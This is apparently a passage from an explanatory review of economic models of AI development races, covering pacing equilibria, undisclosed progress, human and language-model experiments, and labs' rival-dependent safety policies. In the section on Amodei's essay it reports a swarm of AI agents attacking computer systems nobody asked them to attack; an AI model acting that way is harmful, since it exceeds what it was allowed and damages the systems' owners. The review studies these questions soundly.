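Each number is a firm's average payoff. Deploying now gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both deploy and get 0.50. Both would get 0.70 if they waited for the test results. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If beta tests reveal nothing and going first wins no extra customers, a firm that deploys while its rival waits gets 0.50, while the rival sees the result and gets 0.70. Each firm would rather let the other take the risk. Choi and colleagues find that this can produce too little early deployment, with one firm or neither deploying early even though the two would earn more in total if both did.

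For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that firms race when the risk of the technology being unsafe is low, hold back too much when it is higher, and all wait when it is very high, as they would if they were acting together. Racing also becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Getting ahead of a rival matters only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, and when the two products share a design, one being safe makes it more likely that the other is too.

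Shared discoveries would make technologies more alike, so in Choi and colleagues' model they could encourage a race to release products. In Gan's model, they end the race to build them, and no release race follows because Gan assumes that labs with the same findings all finish at the same time. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making firms liable for more of the harm they cause. They also say governments may need to regulate deployment directly, because a firm sometimes rushes only out of fear that its rival will.

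Learning from a rival's mistakes also requires that firms can recover from them. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that the system then does no further harm. That assumption might fit a self-driving car with a dangerous fault, which they mention as another use for their model. It does not fit the disasters in the 2013 model or in Gan's, which destroy the technology's value for everyone, including the firm that waited.

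## Can developers that watch each other slow down together?

Developers in the 2013 model choose only once, but real companies can watch a rival and go slowly for as long as it does. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this keeps two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without government help. It can do so if the danger is large compared with what racing adds to profits, and if neither firm can hide its progress for long. Even then the firms may race, because racing is also an equilibrium unless the danger is very high. A long lead can also make the leader less willing to slow down, whereas in the 2013 model it makes the leader safer.

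### The call to pace the frontier

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

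On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Amodei also called for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and for governments to seek a global arrangement later. According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

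Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, dated 24 September, starts from Amodei's essay and asks when firms would pace themselves out of self-interest.

### How the model works

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep adjusting their speeds, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), while the safety threshold rises at a constant rate, g, between 0 and 1. The higher of the two firms' capabilities is the *frontier*. While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. After a pause, the most advanced model remains dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

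A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) per unit of time, so its profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which are the values behind one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the danger, λ, is the same everywhere above the threshold, a case they discuss as well. Two firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed 0.5 and take no risk. If both race, their profits grow twice as fast until a disaster ends them. As a multiple of its initial profit per unit of time, each firm's future is worth:

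- 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400 if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ) if both race

Racing is therefore worth 0.435 at a danger of 0.3 and 0.370 at a danger of 0.7.

These numbers are not estimates, and the time unit has no fixed length. If one unit is ten years, the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, and a danger of 0.7 means roughly a 7 per cent chance of disaster in each year above the threshold.

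### Three levels of danger

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If a firm's rival is going to race anyway, racing instead of pacing adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its own profits, which is 1. The first number is smaller because the rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem compares the danger with these two numbers:

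- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do the firms pace forever from a level start on the threshold.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

When the danger rises with distance above the threshold, the theorem uses an *effective* danger, which is the constant danger that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as the rising danger does.

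At a danger of 0.3, an agreement between the firms would not help, because both prefer to race. Racing makes their profits grow faster by 0.5, and the danger offsets only 0.3 of that, so their average profits are higher at every future date, even counting the chance that a disaster has already ended them. But if they race, a disaster is certain eventually, and it comes after about 3.3 time units on average. In the model, a firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also considered the harm to society would pace more readily. By the same formulas, racing would be worth no more than pacing if each firm also had to pay damages equal to about 0.27 time units of its profit at the time of the disaster.

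At a danger of 0.7, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. If its rival races, the frontier keeps rising at full speed, and the firm that slowed faces the same danger with lower profits. What each does depends on what it expects of the other, as in the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that react to each other's past behaviour. Two such firms could pace until either one races, after which both race forever. In this middle range of danger, the threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

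Above 1, a firm ahead of a racing rival gains by pacing along the threshold while its lead lasts, even if the race resumes afterwards. So permanent racing can no longer be each firm's best plan in every situation.

A more dangerous technology can therefore lead to less risk, as in Stafford and colleagues' results on risk compensation. If better safeguards lowered the danger from 0.7 to 0.3, firms that could have avoided a race would both want one. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms could pace even at a danger of 0.3.

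Harsher competition can also help developers slow down together. If a rival's progress hurt a firm's profits more, with β at 1.5 instead of 1, the firms would gain less from racing together and the lower cutoff would fall to 0.25. In the 2013 model, by contrast, higher enmity never makes the leader safer, because developers choose only once, so the threat of a damaging race cannot restrain them.

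### Why a leader may refuse to wait

Now suppose one firm is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races to catch up. The leader can wait, by pacing along the threshold or pausing above it, until the firms are level and both keep to a safe pace. The leader can instead keep racing, which preserves its lead but exposes both firms to the danger.

At a danger of 0.7, racing is worth 0.370 to the leader, relative to its current profit. If it is exactly on the threshold with a lead of Δ, waiting is worth

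1/3 + exp(−6Δ)/15

This is 0.400 when the lead is tiny, because the firms start pacing together almost immediately. It falls towards 0.333 as the lead grows, because the leader spends longer losing its advantage. The two options are equal at a lead of about 0.10, and a leader with more than that keeps racing.

A leader above the threshold also faces the danger while it waits, so it will wait only if its lead is smaller.

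| Frontier's distance above the threshold | Largest lead at which the leader waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 |
| 0.02 | 0.033 |
| 0.035 | 0 |

Once they are more than 0.035 above the threshold, even level firms race forever, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Two racing firms reach that point within 0.07 time units of crossing the threshold, or about eight months if the unit is ten years. Firms that recognise the threshold late may therefore be unable to return to a pace they would have kept if they had started at it. Higher danger raises the limit, but only to 0.093 at a danger of 1.2.

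A leader in the 2013 model can use its lead to take more care over safety and still finish first, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. A firm earns extra profit for as long as it stays ahead, and waiting uses up its lead, so a leader that is far ahead races when the danger is intermediate. Once the danger is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead is.

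The follower's plan to catch up deters the leader from pacing. If the follower instead moved at the leader's pace and kept the gap constant, pacing would be worth 0.400 to each firm relative to its own current profit, compared with 0.370 for racing, however wide the gap. By the same reasoning as for level firms, the threat of a race could hold both to this arrangement. The follower would do better than in a race, but worse than if the leader let it catch up.

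Amodei's proposal is closer to this frozen gap than to Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A slowdown that preserves the leader's position may be the easiest kind for the leader to accept, but it also gives rivals and regulators reason to be suspicious.

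### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability instantly. AI companies often keep their newest models private for a while, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A new model becomes public, earns money and creates danger only L time units after the firm builds it.

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices after L and races too, but by then the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. At a danger of 0.7, cheating is worth

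0.455 − 0.084 × exp(−2.2L)

relative to the firm's profit when its first secret models come out. With no lag this is 0.370, the value of an ordinary race. It reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.20, so pacing holds only if secret progress shows within that time. The cheat's lead is then about 0.10, and its profits are about 10 per cent higher than they would be if the two firms were level at the same frontier. A lag of 0.20 is two years if the time unit is ten years, but only ten weeks if the unit is one year.

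The longest tolerable lag rises steeply with the danger, and so does the largest lead that a leader on the threshold will give up.

| Danger | Value of racing together | Largest lead the leader gives up | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | pacing fails | pacing fails |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | any | any |

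Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at any lag. At a danger of 1.2, cheating would be worth 0.370 even if the rival never found out, less than the 0.400 from pacing. The danger alone is enough to deter cheating, so the firms don't need monitoring. In this version, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger, because a firm that expects an equally advanced rival to race cannot lower the danger by slowing down.

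Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Disclosure can make close rivals more reckless in one-shot games, but it helps in their model because a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond.

Several proposals could shorten the lag. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Larsen and Dean would then cap the share used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. According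 to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

An auditor shortens the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's sense only if rivals learn what it finds or trust it to raise the alarm. If it reports only to the company's board, competitors remain as uncertain as before.

### When stopping is permanent

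In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again at any time. A month earlier, in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) had modeled two firms, each of which advances at full speed until it stops. A firm that has stopped cannot restart, perhaps because rebuilding its teams would cost too much. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

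If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop at a finite point. A firm whose rival had frozen at the same level would keep going only until the danger of a little more capability outweighed the profit from it. No equilibrium goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, each firm would like the other to stop first. The firm that stops first earns less while its rival advances, and it remains exposed to the danger. When profits take the same form as before and the danger is constant and larger than α, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

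(λ − α + β)/(rα)

With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1), this is 15 time units. If the delay is shorter, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium. In general, when detection is fast enough, they overshoot the stopping point by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Faster detection can backfire if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose, with the same numbers, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Even this small chance matters, because stopping safely together is worth more than eight times as much as racing to the end.

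| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 time units | Stop at the same moment, or race forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 | Only race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stop, since going first now pays |

When news that a rival has stopped travels slowly, a firm loses a lot by waiting for proof, so two willing firms may as well stop together at an agreed time. When news travels somewhat faster, each firm loses little enough by waiting that it prefers to see proof first, so neither stops. When news travels very fast, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow almost at once.

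In the model with adjustable speeds, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and a company that moves computing power from research to customers can move it back. Adjustable speed therefore seems to describe what company leaders proposed in September better than permanent stopping does. Permanent stopping would fit a company that closed its research programme, or an agreement to dismantle data centres.

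### Which assumptions does pacing need?

A third firm could change the result considerably. If it races no matter what the other two do, they can stay safe only until it catches up, so they are in the same position as a leader whose rival never slows down. Waiting is then worthwhile only above the upper cutoff. Companies in other countries might behave this way.

Fudenberg and Koh's follower can also race equally fast whether the leader races or paces. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If the follower can manage only three quarters of full speed while the leader paces, then at a danger of 0.7 the largest lead that a leader on the threshold would give up rises from about 0.10 to 0.15.

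The two firms also have the same top speed, so a leader that lets its rival catch up cannot win back the lead by racing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, not being a few months ahead in research. A developer that could pull ahead again would lose less by waiting, but it would also gain more from breaking out later, so its rival would have more reason to watch it closely.

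In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, but Amodei's case for pacing depends on using the extra time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the AI systems of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. In the model, that would mean slow safety progress. If g were 0.1, the cutoffs would be 0.9 and 1.8, and the firms would race at a danger of 0.7. If researchers learn about safety mainly from more capable systems, slowing the frontier also slows the threshold, and pacing is worth less than the formulas imply. The threshold would rise faster if the firms moved computing power into safety research, but each would have some reason to leave that spending to the other, since both benefit equally.

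Both firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies have to judge it from tests and incidents, and they may disagree. A company that honestly believed it was still below the threshold would speed up, and a rival with a more cautious estimate would see this as cheating. If the firms had threatened to race forever after any departure, this mistake would start a permanent race.

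The fixed lag leaves out AI's contribution to its own development, which is Amodei's first reason for pacing. A company could use a secret model to build the next one faster. If a cheat could move at 1.5 times the normal top speed until its rival noticed, and both then raced normally, the longest tolerable lag at a danger of 0.7 would fall from about 0.20 to 0.055. But a secret model that was dangerous from the moment it existed would make cheating less attractive, because the cheat would risk its current profits before earning any new ones.

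Firms that cooperate do so for profit, and the most profitable arrangement may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that if r + λ is less than α and the danger is between the two cutoffs, the firms can make more profit by taking turns racing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each accepts some danger during the other's turn in exchange for a profitable turn of its own. The firms in the example are too impatient for this, since r + λ is 3.7 and α is 2.

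In the middle range of danger, the firms also have to expect each other to pace. Public statements are an obvious way to create that expectation, but they have already led to a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers, relying on the companies' public statements, accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Each firm in the model reacts to what it sees, without a contract, but if a firm publicly promises to slow down when others do, a court may treat that promise as part of an agreement.

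A legal speed limit would not depend on what firms expect of each other. Amodei proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, in a follow-up essay reviewed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if both firms start on the threshold, a law that kept them at speed g would also work at a danger of 0.3, where neither firm would choose to pace. It would lower each firm's value from 0.435 to 0.400, so both would have a reason to oppose it.

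## Do people and companies behave as the models predict?

The little evidence from real behaviour does not settle whether developers become less careful when their lead is small or when they are behind. It better supports the prediction that developers respond to what their rivals do. In an experiment published in July 2026, pairs of people competed for money in a technology race, and players took more risks after their rival had done so. The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weak, and the experiment did not test whether a close race does. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rules that tie some of their precautions to what competitors do, but these rules are not evidence of how either company acts under pressure.

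### Races between imitators

The experiment builds on models whose players do not reason about their rivals at all. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine a population of 100 developers that race against each other in pairs. In each round a developer works either Safely or Unsafely, and each developer follows one of three habits:

- always Safe
- always Unsafe
- conditionally Safe, which means starting Safe and then copying the rival's last move

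From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy the habit that earns more. Occasionally, a developer switches habits at random. The researchers use *evolutionary game theory* to calculate how common each habit becomes in the long run.

Unsafe work is faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it can cause a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. Suppose that Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, that a developer who is always Unsafe has a 60 per cent chance of a setback, and that the prize is so large and so near that earnings along the way hardly matter. If the prize is worth 1 and a Safe developer takes one unit of time to finish, two Safe developers finish together and each get 0.5 per unit of time. An Unsafe developer racing a Safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 per unit of time, or 0.6 after allowing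 for setbacks.

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Developers earn 0.5 each if all are Safe and only 0.3 each if all are Unsafe. But a developer that meets both kinds equally often earns 0.45 by being Unsafe and 0.25 by being Safe, so Unsafe work spreads. In general, if Unsafe work is s times as fast (s here is a speed, not a safety level), developers are better off all being Safe than all being Unsafe when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. Safe work spreads only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, imitation leads developers into Unsafe work that leaves them all worse off. Below 33 per cent, Unsafe work spreads and leaves them all better off, so Han and colleagues warn that regulating it could do harm.

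Copying a rival helps when the prize is very distant, but not when it is near, because a conditionally Safe developer then falls behind an Unsafe rival in the first round and cannot catch up. If a race takes a million rounds instead of a hundred, the earnings in each round matter more than the prize, and the Safe and conditionally Safe strategies take over at the same 60 per cent risk. When the risk is low, a distant prize can make developers more cautious than is good for them.

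These results assume that every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) modeled races in which some developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe work became less common at almost every combination of speed and risk. When every developer had the same number of competitors, as on a grid, the results barely changed from the original model. The few companies building the most advanced AI all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

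The developers in these models all start level, so the models have no equivalent of the capability gap Δ in the 2013 model, where the leader's safety level is Δ/e. They predict that Unsafe work depends on how large the risk is and how far away the prize is.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this model into a game for people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and 340 finished. Each participant represented a company and raced one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's move and progress.

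| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The first two columns of numbers show the player's earnings for the round. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

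Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was fixed for each pair. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

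The table gives a player's average total earnings if both players stick to one move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the best reply is to match the rival's choice, as in the stag hunt.

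Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and this means that always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three versions. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 per cent, a player who does this has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

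### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypotheses that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their choices in a gambling task would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their gambling choices barely predicted how often they did so.

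The researchers then added the 10 per cent version, in which people played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the 60 per cent version is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The adjustment matters because South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

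An evolutionary model of the same game fits these choices poorly unless it includes a lot of noise. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reconstructed the model at its main setting and found that it predicts Unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 per cent at the three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han came closer to people's behaviour by making imitation much less reliable. At their best-fitting setting, when a player compares itself with another who earns 50 units more, it copies that player only about 62 per cent of the time. They chose that setting to fit the same data, so the match is not an independent test of the model.

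The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after the registered hypotheses had failed. The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards, and looked for anything in the history of a race that predicted the next move.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Among players who had just played Safe in a race of average closeness, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In a simpler regression, the odds were 2.3 times as high.

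The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which adjusts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play. There the odds are 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent reaction may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But a pair may also play Unsafe throughout because each player keeps reacting to the other, in which case the adjustment removes part of a real effect.

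The first round mattered less. Players who opened with Unsafe had about 24 per cent higher odds of playing Unsafe later, but this estimate was only marginally significant. All the variables together explained little of the variation between decisions, so most of what individual players did can't be predicted from the state of the race.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead reduces Unsafe play and falling behind increases it. Their regressions support this only in some situations. One step ahead is the lead a player gets from two more Unsafe rounds than the rival. Adding up the terms of their fullest regression gives the effect of such a lead on the odds of playing Unsafe next:

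| What happened in the last round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower odds |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 8% lower odds |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 19% higher odds |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher odds |

Only the estimate for two Safe moves has its own significance test, and it is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). In the simpler regression, which averages over the four situations, players who are further ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

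Some of the positive effects may come from selection. Unsafe moves put a player in front, so leaders tend to be people who like playing Unsafe. Winners in the experiment played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This selection could hide a real tendency of trailing players to take risks. To separate selection from the effect of being ahead or behind, researchers would have to give randomly chosen players a head start, but this experiment started every pair level.

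Even if trailing players did take more risks, the rules of the game would give them a reason other than fear of a rival's victory. Because a loser cannot suffer a setback, a player who is behind earns 1.4 more per round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing unless they catch up. Losing can even earn more than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first. The copier stays half a step behind and earns about 17 units on average, while the winner averages about 12 because they usually lose everything.

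The experiment therefore does not test Stafford and colleagues' theory that a laggard will risk a shared disaster to avoid defeat. The game had no shared disaster, and a player who lost to a rival only missed the prize. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win. This supports the idea that laggards are drawn to long shots, but not that they will endanger others.

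The prediction that closeness lowers safety remains untested. The regressions measure how far ahead or behind a player is, so they treat a one-step lead and a one-step deficit as opposites. A test of closeness would have to count both as one step apart and compare them with a level race. The rules of the game suggest that closeness should matter, since one Unsafe move decides a level race and makes no difference to a player five steps behind.

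The clearest finding is that people answer Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves. This fits models in which developers watch each other and choose again, such as Fudenberg and Koh's. It also resembles how people behave in repeated games unrelated to technology, such as the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, where copying the other player's last move is one of the strategies researchers find most often. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that races produce a special kind of recklessness.

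### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table compares how often five of the models played Unsafe with the figures for people and for the reconstructed evolutionary model.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
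| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Anthropic's models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Under the payoffs above, a player would do this if it expected its rival to make the same choice, which is a reasonable expectation for a model playing its own copy.

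People were much more varied than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped 760 records of the first five rounds by similar sequences of moves and found eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's records fell into three and all of Opus 5's into two. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did on average, but its choices depended on different things. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in predicting people's next move, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5's weight of 51 per cent was closest to that of people, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

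The models also responded differently to being behind. In races among three to five copies of the same model, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described its executive as fond of risk, leaders played Unsafe more often than those in last place, at 63 per cent against 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which copies that play Unsafe more often are more likely to take the lead. GPT-5.4 nano's rate hardly depended on its position. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals.

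The prompt changed the models' behaviour far more than the race did. Switching the prompt from the most cautious description to the most adventurous raised a model's Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk had no detectable effect on how often they played Unsafe.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They do not report the same test for the models in the table. Identical incentives produced nearly opposite behaviour in different models, which is useful to know for anyone thinking of letting AI agents make competitive decisions. The results provide little evidence about companies, which make decisions through managers, boards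 and lawyers.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on the precautions they will take with dangerous models. Both policies now include conditions about competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The accompanying post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, summarised the rule as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism. Before making a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI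 developer".

The last condition rules out the undercutting between equal developers in the 2013 model, because OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. If two companies both kept this rule, neither could start a cycle of cuts between them, and a careless third company could pull their safeguards down only to a level still above its own. Likewise, the leader in the 2013 model stays more careful than the laggard. The promise is only as reliable as OpenAI's own comparison of the two companies' safeguards, though OpenAI also promises to share information to support its claim.

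Anthropic's policy has changed more. The original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

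The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 has an appendix of promises that depend on competitors. The promises mainly concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
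| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit to it. The first promise resembles the Δ/e formula, since the company takes full precautions when its lead is large and stops guaranteeing them when the lead shrinks. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model less well, because in that model a long lead can make the leader less willing to wait. The second promise is closer to their pacing equilibrium.

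The resemblance is weak evidence that the models are right, because people at both companies wrote these rules with a race in mind, and both documents use the phrase "race to the bottom". A rule written to prevent what a theory predicts will naturally look like the theory. Anthropic also justifies the change with a forecast. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but says this situation "has not yet arisen".

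Competition may not be the only reason for the change. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it said that two years of experience had shown the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits. A company that found its commitments too rigid or too hard to meet would want to loosen them even without a close rival.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows why the direction of a single change proves little. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began revising its safety framework in August, after its Astra model came near the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. OpenAI also introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards,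 but the post still linked to the 2025 framework.

OpenAI thus added expensive precautions while it had close competitors, which seems to contradict the idea that close competition lowers safety. But its estimate of the danger had also risen, and most race models predict more care when a disaster looks more likely or worse. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare similar AI models that companies released with different leads, and to measure the precautions companies took rather than their policies.

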